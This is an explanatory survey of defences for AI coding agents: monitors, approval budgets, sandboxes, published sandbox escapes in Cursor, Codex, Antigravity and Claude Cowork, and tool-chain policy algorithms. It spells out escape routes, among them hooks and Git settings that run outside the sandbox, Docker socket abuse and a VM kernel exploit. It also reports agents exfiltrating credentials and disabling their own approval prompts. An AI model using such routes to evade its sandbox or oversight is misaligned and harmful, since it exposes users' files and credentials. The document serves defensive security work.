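In an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

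### Filters, prompts and monitors compared

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several kinds of defence on the same 13 tasks and 12 tools. Some tried to make the model resist injected text. Others were monitors, which are fixed code outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call.

The attacks targeted two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attempts for each combination of defence and model. The table shows how often these real runs carried out the attacker's goal.

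| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning, with untrusted text marked | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and a model that detects attacks | 10% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1% | 8% |

The strictest monitor permitted only what the user's task required and restricted where confidential data could go. With this monitor in place, the models still issued calls for the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attempts, but the monitor blocked nearly all of them. The few successful attacks all came from one task, in which the agent put false information in a report it was allowed to write, which no check on destination or format would have caught.

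The simple and stricter argument checks performed about equally because these models did not vary the form of their arguments to get past a filter. In a direct test of the monitors' code on 33 harmful variants, the tool list admitted 27, the simple checks 18, the stricter checks 6, and the task-limited monitor 1.

The detector did even better than the monitor on the larger model, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, none designed to fool the detector. On the smaller model, the detector also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 50% to 37%. The task-limited monitor had an advantage too, because its permissions matched the researchers' definition of what each task authorised. A company would have to work out those permissions for itself. Neither model is close to the current frontier, so the percentages are less useful than the comparison between a model's resistance and a fixed limit.

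### The case for an approval budget

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated human approval and taint tracking rather than testing them in these real runs. They assumed a reviewer would catch 90% of harmful requests at first and fewer as requests accumulated.

Even a reviewer who never tires is a weak defence against an attacker who can make repeated requests. By the formula used earlier for connected tools, a reviewer with a 10% chance of missing each harmful request has a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten such requests. The researchers therefore propose an approval budget, a fixed number of approval requests per task, after which the harness automatically refuses any more.

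The next table gives their simulated results for a model fully under an attacker's control, with human approval and taint tracking but no monitor. Severe actions include running shell commands and changing a system's configuration.

| Approval requests allowed | Tasks with a severe harmful action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
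| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A budget limits the damage, but even a single request leaves substantial risk. The task-limited monitor reduced severe actions to zero with or without a budget. Asking a person to approve only severe actions then added nothing, because the monitor had already blocked all the harmful ones. Review was more useful when untrusted content had entered the session and the agent tried to do something the monitor allowed, such as write a report. In the simulation, this review reduced successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%.

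Limiting approvals makes sense, since an attacker shouldn't get unlimited chances to catch a reviewer off guard. But the simulated tasks needed only one to three calls and less than one approval on average, whereas a coding session may involve dozens of prompts. The suggested budget of one or two would stop much of that work unless a sandbox or monitor handled routine commands without requiring approval.

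Claude Code's auto mode has a similar limit, but it counts refusals. After three in a row or twenty in a session, the harness stops and asks for user input, or ends the process if no user is present. This limits how many rejected commands an attacker can try, but it doesn't stop a harmful command that the classifier approves the first time.

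## Isolating the execution tool from the machine it runs on

Command filters and approval prompts depend on checking a command before it runs, but the text of a command such as `make test` shows little about what the build file will do. A sandbox limits what the command can reach while it runs, so if the limit holds, nobody has to work out the build file's behavior in advance.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which only limits on what the tool could reach could have helped. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences depend on spotting instructions that conflict with what the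 user wants, but the user had supplied these instructions. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach would have prevented the theft whatever Claude did.

### Four questions about a sandbox

Four questions show how well isolated an execution tool is:

- Which files can its code read, and which can it change?
- Which network addresses can it reach?
- Which credentials does it hold?
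- Which other programs can it call, including services already running on the machine?

The answers depend on one another, because code that can read every file can also read every password stored in a file, and code that can call a more powerful program can often use that program's access. The table lists the usual answers for the main forms of isolation, though developers can loosen or tighten any of them.

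| Form | Files | Network | Credentials | Other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | All the user's files | Everything the machine can reach | All that the user's account can open | Any program or service on the host |
| Process limits (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | Host files that the rules allow | Addresses that the rules allow | Any in files it may read | Host programs and services, unless the rules block them |
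| Container | Its own files and any shared folders | Usually open unless someone restricts it | Any that someone passes in or leaves in a shared folder | Programs in the container, and host services it can connect to |
| Container with gVisor | Same as a container | Same as a container | Same as a container | Same as a container |
| Virtual machine | Its own disk and any shared folders | Whatever the host's virtual network allows | Any that someone passes in or leaves in a shared folder | Programs in the virtual machine, and host services it can connect to |

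The forms of isolation also differ in how hard they are to escape. This depends mostly on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which opens files, makes connections and starts programs for all other software. Code that calls the host's kernel directly may be able to escape by exploiting a flaw in it.

Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux restrict an ordinary program running on the host. Seatbelt applies a list of rules, called a profile, when the program starts. Lisichkin (2026) stresses in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that the program still shares the host's kernel, so the isolation is only as good as the profile. A container gives code its own set of files but normally also shares the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel, so code in the container can't reach many of the host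 kernel's flaws. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. An attacker needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, or in something the host shares with it, to escape.

### Which products use which form

Anthropic uses three of these forms. In the claude.ai chat application, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. Claude Code uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's own machine. Its sandbox lets commands read files, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the sandbox mostly don't need approval. However, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command is sandboxed, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can still let a command run outside it.

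Anthropic does not expect Claude Cowork's users to judge shell commands. When Cowork runs locally on a desktop, it executes code in a virtual machine connected to a folder the user chooses. Anthropic's help page says that Cowork sessions now run by default in a temporary sandbox on the company's servers, and that local execution remains available for existing desktop deployments.

Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity all use Seatbelt on Macs. Such products are hard to compare from the outside because vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a post praising Anthropic's account of the same name, Willison (2026) says he often complains about this. Much of what the public knows about these four products' sandboxes comes from people who have broken out of them.

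### How a permitted file gets out of the sandbox

In July 2026 Pillar Security published seven ways to escape these four products' sandboxes. Cohen and colleagues report that in almost every case the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

The plainest example comes from Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*. A hook is a command that a coding tool runs automatically at a set moment, such as when the agent finishes its turn. Cursor supported hooks written for Claude Code, and it would read them from a settings file in the project folder. Cohen gave the agent its instructions directly, but they could equally have been in a README that the agent read. The attack then goes as follows:

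1. The agent writes a short script in the project folder, along with a settings file that names the script as a hook.
2. The sandbox permits both writes because they are inside the project.
3. The agent ends its turn. Nothing harmful has run yet.
4. Cursor's hook engine, which is outside the sandbox, reads the settings file and runs the script.
5. The script runs with the user's rights, without a prompt for approval.

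The settings file carries the attack, but the agent never makes the call that uses it. A record of the agent's tool calls would show only new files in a folder where the agent regularly writes files. The last step of the chain ran outside the sandbox, so even a perfect limit on the agent's own commands would not have stopped it.

Cursor's advisory rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10. Check Point Research found a related problem in Claude Code, which ran hooks from a stranger's project without confirmation. Anthropic says it received three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 of project code running before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it reads the project's settings.

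### Pillar's four failure modes

Cohen and colleagues sort the seven findings into four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Product | What got past the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of blocked operations that is incomplete | Antigravity | A program started by macOS's own launcher | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | A hook in a settings file | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
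| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | An altered Python interpreter | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | Git settings in an unexpected place | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Project settings that act as code | Antigravity | A task that runs when the project opens | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Commands trusted by name | Codex | A Git command that can write files | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
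| Local services outside the sandbox | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | A container started by Docker Desktop | Fixed by Cursor only |

A Seatbelt profile can deny everything by default and list what the program needs, or allow everything by default and list what to block. Antigravity's profile allowed everything by default. As a separate protection, macOS tags files created by a sandboxed program, and its launcher refuses to start tagged programs. But the profile let the agent attach a kind of file system that can't hold the tags, so the launcher started the agent's program outside the sandbox. Lisichkin argues that a list of blocked operations would never be complete, because macOS offers too many operations. Denying by default takes more work and breaks things at first, but it also blocks operations that nobody thought of.

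**Settings that act as code.** Editors run many small programs to analyse a project. Cursor's Python extension looks for Python interpreters in the project and runs each one to learn its version. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent replace one of these interpreters with his own program. Blocking the usual folder names for Python environments would not have helped, because the extension recognises an environment by the files in it. *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the fix.

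The Git case is similar. Git, which records a project's history, can run helper programs named in a project's settings. Cursor stopped the agent from changing the usual settings file. But Cohen (2026) points out in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that the sandbox's rule covered only the usual path, and Git lets a project keep its settings elsewhere. Cursor's Git extension detected the new project and ran a Git status check, which started the helper outside the sandbox.

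Antigravity's file-writing tools blocked changes to several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but not to the one that lists automatic tasks. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) used that file to plant a command that ran on the host the next time the user opened the project, possibly long after the agent had finished its work. The injected text only had to get the agent to suggest a restart.

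**Commands trusted by name.** Codex skipped both the sandbox and the approval prompt for a few Git commands that it treated as read-only. One of them had an option that could write a file, which Fogel used in *GitPwned* (2026) to change the project's Git settings. The next routine Git comparison then ran a program chosen by the attacker. Bugcrowd, which screens such reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused to comply. Fogel replied that a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth, and that Codex had no other safeguard against the command. OpenAI released a fix on 4 February 2026. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects the arguments and settings of Git commands and asks for approval unless the commands are read-only.

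Fogel also mentions an earlier escape in which Codex based its sandbox's limits on a working folder that the model chose, which let the model control where it was allowed to write.

### Services that act for the agent

The Docker finding shows why the question about other programs matters even when a profile denies everything by default. Docker Desktop runs containers on a developer's computer through a background service, which receives requests from other programs through a socket, a connection point on the same machine. The service has far more access than a sandboxed agent. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) cites Docker's warning that only trusted users should control the service, because it can share any folder on the host with a container.

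*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an agent that asks Docker to start a container with special privileges, which can read and write the user's whole home folder. The sandbox stops the agent from writing there directly but doesn't control Docker. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with Docker in place of the compiler, because Docker uses its own authority for anything that can reach its socket.

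The same chain worked in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI when the agent had network access. Cursor treated it as a serious flaw and fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* lists Docker Desktop and a related developer tool as preconditions. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because its current permissions block such sockets unless the user's profile allows them. The Gemini CLI team said it had already documented the risk.

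OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the default holds, since a user who deliberately opens the Docker socket has already given up most of the sandbox's protection. The Gemini CLI answer is weaker, because someone who turns on network access so that an agent can download packages probably doesn't expect this to open their home folder too. AkitaOnRails made Docker access opt-in in the AI-Jail sandbox, with an explicit warning, which seems the better default.

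A service elsewhere on the network can have the same effect. PentesterLab (2026) reports OpenAI's account of an agent that left an isolated test environment through an unknown flaw in a proxy that stored software packages.

### How serious the findings are

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity. It said the vulnerabilities were difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing injected instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the news site Neowin, says Google did not patch either vulnerability.

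Google's argument is good for the launcher escape, which required the user to turn off Secure Mode, a default setting, and let all commands run without approval. It is less convincing for the task file, which got past Secure Mode. Developers open projects written by strangers every day, and much of a coding agent's job is to read them. If the attack needs only a poisoned project and a restart, the main difficulty is getting the model to follow the malicious instructions.

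Pillar's series gives little evidence of how often a model would obey. Several demonstrations used instructions typed straight to the agent, the easiest way to reproduce a flaw. The Codex demonstration used outside documentation, but Fogel gives no success rate. Pillar also has a commercial interest in this part of the problem, because it sells a product that watches for programs acting on files an agent wrote. Still, the findings are about what happens after the model complies, and Cursor's fixes and OpenAI's payments largely support them.

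Most of Cursor's fixes were available well before Pillar published. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates version 3.0 to 2 April. It also describes two more sandbox escapes, both rated 9.8 out of 10, that Cato's researchers found and Cursor fixed in the same version. With so many flaws found in one product's sandbox in a few months, there are probably others.

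### Closing the gap between writing and running

Cursor and Antigravity each tried to stop the agent from writing to a list of dangerous files, and both lists had gaps. An allowlist of writable files would be safer, but a coding agent has to write build files, tests and scripts, any of which may later run on the host.

Lisichkin therefore concludes that no list of files will be enough while a program outside the sandbox trusts what the agent wrote. He proposes that the editor stop running such settings automatically. Cohen suggests running hooks under the same limits as the agent's own commands, or asking for approval with a prompt that names the command and the file it came from. Running the helpers inside the sandbox seems the soundest option, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous file. It would also cover the Python extension, which only needs to read a version number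 and doesn't need full access to the user's account.

Another option is to put the whole project in a container or virtual machine and do all the work there, including builds and tests. Anthropic publishes a container for running Claude Code unattended in this way. The protection ends if the developer opens the same folder in an ordinary editor on the host, and many will, because their tools are there.

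### An escape from a virtual machine

Claude Cowork's virtual machine was, as described, a much stronger barrier. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Cowork could see only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder on the host, and that credentials stayed in the host's keychain. Two months later researchers at Accomplish AI reported an attack they called SharedRoot. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* says the agent could read files across the Mac, including cloud credentials and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines.

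TechRadar quotes Oren Yomtov, Accomplish AI's principal security researcher, as saying that the researchers connected a folder to a new Cowork session and "sent one short message", and the agent escaped its virtual machine. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel gave the agent root access (full administrator rights) inside it. From there, the agent could read and write files on the Mac.

The kernel flaw alone would have given the agent control of only the virtual machine. SOCRadar notes that the file-sharing design also had to expose writable files. The Mac's other files must therefore have been available to the virtual machine's root user, with only the permissions inside the virtual machine keeping ordinary users out. Anthropic's May account makes this more plausible, since it says only two of Cowork's six main protections would survive if the agent gained root access there. The other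 four depended on the guest operating system, which the agent had taken over.

The headline of SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* is misleading. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, but according to the article, Linux developers fixed this one in mid-June, before Accomplish AI published on 23 July. An up-to-date kernel in the virtual machine would have blocked this route, but updating macOS does not by itself update the Linux system that an application runs in a virtual machine.

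Anthropic classified the report as "Informative" and treated the researchers' further suggestions as extra layers of defence. That classification seems too mild for an attack that exposed the files the virtual machine was meant to protect. However, SOCRadar found no confirmed use by attackers, and the researchers had demonstrated the attack on their own Mac. Cowork's move to the cloud also puts the user's computer out of reach in most new sessions, but it doesn't help people who still run Cowork locally.

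A virtual machine is still worth having, because the agent wouldn't have needed a kernel flaw to read those files without one. But the host should refuse to share anything outside the chosen folder, so that an attacker who takes over the guest gains no access to other host files. Anthropic draws a related lesson from its own incidents, in which well-tested components held up better than the parts it had built around them.

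### The calendar attack in each sandbox

In LayerX's calendar attack, Claude used a command runner without a sandbox to download a stranger's code and run its build file. Suppose the command runner had instead been inside each form of isolation in turn, with access to one project folder and to the site hosting the code. Without any network access, the download would have failed.

| Isolation of the command runner | Harm the build could still do |
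|---|---|
| None, as in LayerX's test | Read, change or delete anything the user can; use stored credentials; install programs |
| Process limits set like Claude Code's | Read most of the user's files, including keys; change the project folder; send data to an approved site |
| Container | Read and change the project folder; send its contents to an approved site; escape through a flaw in the shared kernel |
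| Container with gVisor | The same harm to the project folder; escape through a flaw in gVisor or the layer beneath it |
| Virtual machine | The same harm to the project folder; escape through a flaw in the virtual machine's software or its file sharing |

Keeping the user's other files and credentials out of reach brings the biggest improvement. Process limits could also do this if they blocked reading as well as writing. Moving from a container to a virtual machine mostly makes escape harder. In every sandboxed row, the build can still leave a file in the project folder that the user's editor later runs on the host.

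These results also assume that the command runner is inside the sandbox, but Anthropic's Cowork runs local MCP servers outside its virtual machine. Anthropic first ran them inside, then moved them out because they were harder to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated and sometimes needed to reach programs on the host. It now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install, as Claude Desktop already did. An extension such as Desktop Commander would therefore run directly on the user's computer, even though the code that Claude writes runs in the virtual machine.

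Isolating the command runner also doesn't restrict the agent's other tools. If Claude could send mail, the same calendar event might contain instructions to forward the week's appointments to a stranger, which Claude could do without running any code.

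## Computing one policy for a whole chain of tools

Another kind of control considers all of an agent's tools together and limits which ones may share a session. The simplest version is a rule of thumb from Meta. A more elaborate version from Microsoft takes a written policy for each tool and computes a joint policy from them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

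- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without restarting from an empty context should not run unsupervised. A person or another reliable check must approve its actions.

The rule extends the lethal trifecta and takes its name from a 2019 rule in Google's Chromium browser project. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the older rule, which lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

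Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads messages from anyone (A), searches the user's inbox (B) and sends replies (C). Because it has all three properties, a spam message could make it forward private mail. The developer can remove A by showing it only mail from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment without real data, or C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or send only drafts that a person has checked.

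An agent may also change properties during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the web first, then makes a one-way switch that removes its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Whatever the agent read on the web is still in its context after the switch, so a planted instruction could do damage if the agent can still change those systems. The switch therefore has to remove both halves of C, the ability to communicate and the ability to change state.

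### Outside text and a command runner

Suppose an agent has a web reader and a command runner on a machine that holds no private data. The agent has A and C. If B means private data, the agent lacks B and so satisfies the rule, but a stranger's web page can still make it run code.

Willison (2025) raised this objection in *New prompt injection papers*, two days after Meta published the rule. He liked that the rule covers more than data theft. But Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", and he pointed out that this pair can do harm without access to private systems or data. Making an exception for it would complicate the rule.

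Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B can change things only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk". Its page now defines B as access to "sensitive systems or private data", the same wording Willison quoted at the time.

On Ayzenberg's reading, a command runner on a developer's laptop has property B even if the laptop holds no secrets, because the developer needs the laptop to work. The rule would then have required supervision in the calendar attack, where the user had turned approvals off. This reading answers the objection, but it leaves the developer to decide which systems are sensitive and whether the sandbox keeps the agent away from them.

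Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes the restriction more narrowly, as a ban on having all three parts of the lethal trifecta at once. That version leaves out changing state, so it lets an agent have both the web reader and the command runner as long as it has no private data. The brief presents the restriction as one proposed mitigation, mainly for higher-risk uses, and warns that it may make agents less useful.

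### The Most Restrictive Set algorithm

In July 2026, researchers at Microsoft proposed a more detailed check in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. Before a session starts, their system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), uses the Most Restrictive Set (MRS) algorithm to combine the policies of all the requested tools into one, or to reject the combination. During the session, DSCC tracks the sensitivity of the data the agent opens.

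Each tool's policy has six parts:

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Controls | Entries from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny |
| Classification, C | The most sensitive data the tool handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted, in rising order |
| Transmission ban, φ | 1 if the tool's data must stay inside the organisation, otherwise 0 |
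| Flow direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally |
| Zones, Z | The parts of the network where the tool may run; any, if the policy names none |
| Session limit, τ | The longest session allowed, 48 hours by default |

The algorithm then takes four steps, and any of them can reject the combination.

1. It looks for policies that contradict each other outright, such as one that bans sending data out and one that permits work on the public internet. It also runs an early version of the data checks in step 3.
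2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool's policy contains. One "deny" outweighs any number of "allow" settings.
3. It combines the rules on data. The session's classification is C_eff = max(C_0, max C_i), where C_0 is the classification of the data the session starts with and C_i is that of tool i. The ban on sending data out is φ_eff = max φ_i, so one tool's ban binds the whole session and no later tool can lift it. The permitted zones are those that all the tools share, Z_eff = ⋂ Z_i. The algorithm rejects the combination if no shared zone remains. It also does so if any tool sends data out while a ban applies or the session's classification is Confidential or higher.
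4. It compares the results of steps 2 and 3. If a tool sends data out, the session's classification is above Public and a control on crossing the organisation's boundary is set to "deny", it rejects the combination.

A combination that passes gets the shortest of its tools' session limits.

The algorithm has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, step 3 also requires every tool's classification to be at least as high as C_eff. Since C_eff is never lower than any tool's classification, a chain can only contain tools at the same level. Taint mode drops this requirement, so a tool rated Internal may handle Confidential data as long as the result stays Confidential.

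### One chain worked by hand

Suppose an agent has to produce a monthly report. It reads the instructions on the company's wiki, queries a database and runs a script on the results. The Microsoft researchers' catalogue has a policy for each tool:

| | Wiki reader | Database query | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Internal | Confidential | Restricted |
| Transmission ban | 0 | 0 | 1 |
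| Flow direction | Internal only | Internal only | Internal only |
| Session limit | 48 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours |

The catalogue lists no zones for these tools, so they may run anywhere. If the session starts with Public data, the calculation is:

- C_eff = max(Public, Internal, Confidential, Restricted) = Restricted
- φ_eff = max(0, 0, 1) = 1
- τ_eff = min(48, 24, 4) = 4 hours

The wiki reader's policy sets an information-flow control to "deny", but none of the three tools sends data out, so step 4 rejects nothing. Taint mode therefore allows the session for up to four hours but bans it from sending data out. Clearance mode rejects the session because the wiki reader and the database tool have no clearance for Restricted data. If the agent also needed to post the report to Slack, both modes would reject the combination.

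The algorithm uses only maximums, minimums and intersections, so adding a tool can never relax the joint policy. The researchers call this monotonicity and conclude that someone reviewing an addition to an approved chain can focus on the new tool instead of auditing the whole chain again.

That conclusion goes too far, because an agent can become more dangerous even as its policy gets stricter. In the report example, adding the shell cuts the session from 24 hours to four and introduces the ban on sending data out. But it also lets the agent run commands, and text from a tool the reviewer approved long before may influence those commands.

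### When every pair passes and the three together fail

Checking tools two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a company has three network zones, A, B and C, and three tools that may each run in two of them:

- tool 1 in A or B;
- tool 2 in B or C;
- tool 3 in A or C.

Tools 1 and 2 can both run in zone B, tools 2 and 3 in C, and tools 1 and 3 in A. But no zone permits all three, because tools 1 and 2 share only B, where tool 3 may not run. The algorithm therefore always checks the full set of tools.

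According to the researchers, only zones can cause a failure that checking tools in pairs would miss, but their fourth step seems to allow another in taint mode. For example, a session might include one tool that sends Public data out, a second that handles Internal data, and a third that handles only Public data but sets a boundary control to "deny". If only the first tool sends data out and only the third sets that control to "deny", every pair passes. Step 4 rejects the three together because the session then has Internal data, a way out and a "deny".

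### How many combinations the algorithm blocks

The researchers tried the algorithm on a catalogue of 32 tools. Ten were common business tools, such as a database query and a Slack notifier, and 22 were modelled on those of a coding agent. Many tools shared a policy, so the catalogue had only 16 policies.

| Combination | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
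| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These rates depend on how the catalogue spreads its policies across the four levels, as the researchers acknowledge. Six are Confidential, five Internal, three Public and two Restricted. Clearance mode rejects all 91 pairs that mix levels, and step 4 rejects four more that involve the email sender, leaving 25 of the 120 pairs. A company that put most of its tools at one level would see far fewer rejections from the same algorithm.

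For this catalogue, taint mode follows an even simpler rule: tools that send data out are kept away from anything that isn't Public. All 51 blocked pairs include such a tool and at least one policy above Public. Any two of the 12 internal-only policies can work together, which gives 66 allowed pairs, and the three Public policies add another three.

The higher failure rates for triples are also less informative than they look, because a triple fails if any of its three pairs fails. The 221 triples that passed in taint mode are the 220 drawn from the twelve internal policies and the one made up of the three Public policies. The catalogue therefore contains no case like the zone example, where the conflict appears only in the full set.

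The researchers did not measure how many real tasks an agent could still complete. Their enumeration counts every pair equally, no matter how often people would use it, and some of the blocked pairs are very common. In clearance mode, the shell can work only with an air-gapped laboratory, so a coding agent can't edit a file and then run the tests. Taint mode allows that, but it doesn't let the agent search the web in the same session.

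The task of comparing the travel policy's mileage rate with the tax authority's would fail in both modes, because the catalogue rates the file reader Confidential, the web client sends data out, and the algorithm doesn't consider whether the file itself is sensitive. The email sender can't work with any other policy, not even the web client's. Under step 4 as written, the email sender would fail even on its own, because it handles Internal data, sends it out and sets a boundary control to "deny".

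### What happens once the session starts

In the second phase, the system looks up the classification of each file or record as the agent opens it. The session's level rises to match the most sensitive item opened so far and never falls. If the agent then tries to send data out despite a ban, the system blocks the call and ends the session.

The researchers illustrate this with three examples instead of measuring it. In one, an agent works with public documents and product prices, then queries employees' salaries. The query succeeds, but the system blocks the agent's next attempt to upload something to the cloud.

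With the catalogue's own policies, however, that session could not have started. The database tool is Confidential and the upload tool sends data out, so the first phase rejects the pair in both modes. The same is true of the paper's harmless example, in which an agent reads documents, queries a product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack. The first phase as described is much less flexible than the system shown in the examples, which lets an agent use powerful tools until it touches something sensitive.

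The second phase is still useful when a tool opens something more sensitive than its policy declares, such as when a web client rated Public fetches a confidential internal page. This phase keeps one sensitivity level for the whole session, which is less precise than labeling each piece of data.

### A wiki reader with a shell

Taint mode permits the wiki reader and the shell together. Suppose someone has put a command on a wiki page, perhaps by pasting in text from a customer, and the agent reads the page and runs the command. The joint policy bans sending data out, but the command can still delete files or change a program that other people use.

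None of the six parts of a tool's policy records whether the tool's output is trustworthy. The four levels, based on the 1973 Bell-LaPadula security model, measure how secret data is. A wiki page that anyone in the company can edit and one that only administrators can edit have the same classification if their contents are equally secret. The algorithm can therefore contain leaks in taint mode, but it has no way to stop injected commands.

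Clearance mode does block this pair, but only because the wiki reader has no clearance for the shell's Restricted data. If the company raised the wiki reader's classification to Restricted, clearance mode would allow the pair, even though the wiki pages would be no more trustworthy than before.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an attacker hijack the agent without leaking data. A comment in a source file made the agent turn off its own approval prompts and run a command. The command in the published demonstration only opened a calculator, so a control that checked only for leaks would have allowed it.

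Even containing leaks depends on accurate policies. The catalogue describes the shell as internal-only, which is true only if a sandbox limits its network access. Without that sandbox, the algorithm will approve combinations based on a limit that doesn't exist.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that checks such claims by watching what a tool does in a test environment and, where possible, reading its source code. The test used eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants. The system was most accurate, at 88%, when it combined the tools' descriptions with their observed behaviour. Adding the source code exposed more powerful features in the harmless tools too, and the main version of the system then rejected two of the eight and restricted the other six.

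### Rules that depend on order

The Most Restrictive Set algorithm gives the same result for any order of tools, even though an agent can leak a private file only if it reads the file before sending something out.

ToolGuardian takes the order of tool calls into account while the agent works. In one case, an agent is permitted to use a database tool and a GitHub project-management client, each harmless on its own. The system blocks a GitHub update after a database query, because the records could end up in an outside service. All three versions of the system judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, including eight with several steps. When the researchers removed the rules on combinations from one version, it wrongly allowed four of those eight. Because the researchers wrote the scenarios and the rules together, the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't measure how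 many dangerous chains they would catch elsewhere.

A fence is a simpler rule that depends on order. It removes every tool that an injected instruction could misuse, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. In the report example, the agent would lose the shell when it opened the wiki page. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that if the agent never gets the tools back, a fence prevents leaks beyond those the task itself would cause, however the model responds to the injected text. The second paper extends the result to hijacks.

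The proof holds only if each injection can trigger at most one call and the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that chooses each call as it goes, like Claude in the calendar attack. Permissions must also be removed early enough. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injection in the email could already have made it send the secret.

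Fences also block legitimate work. In one of Dongol's examples, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well as the biller. A fence that removes the payment tool when the agent reads the bill stops both payments. Restricting payments to a list of known billers would block only the payment to the attacker, though it wouldn't stop an injection that made the agent pay a listed biller twice. For the monthly report, the company could similarly replace the shell with a tool that runs only the report script.

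Dongol points out that a system refusing every call would pass the security test, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job. The same applies to the Microsoft researchers' block rates, which would reach 100% if the algorithm rejected everything.

### The case for blocking too much

The Microsoft researchers accept that their algorithm will block some legitimate work. They argue that this is better than risking a leak, because a company can notice a wrongly blocked chain and correct the policy, but it can't undo a leak. Each rejection identifies the tool and the control responsible, so someone can quickly see whether the policy is too broad.

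One proposal is that the people who build a tool should write its policy, because they know best what it does. But they also want the tool to work without interruptions, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so a central security team would set the classification scheme and minimum levels. If a policy blocked a chain, only that policy's owner could relax it.

The argument is sound for a single decision about sensitive data, but it is a weaker reason to run the algorithm on every session, which the researchers recommend as a safe default. They say little functionality is lost because tools at the same level can nearly always work together, but a coding agent in their own catalogue needs tools at several levels to do its basic job. People also tend to turn off controls that get in their way, as many have done with approval prompts and containers, so a rule that blocks too much may protect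 nothing.

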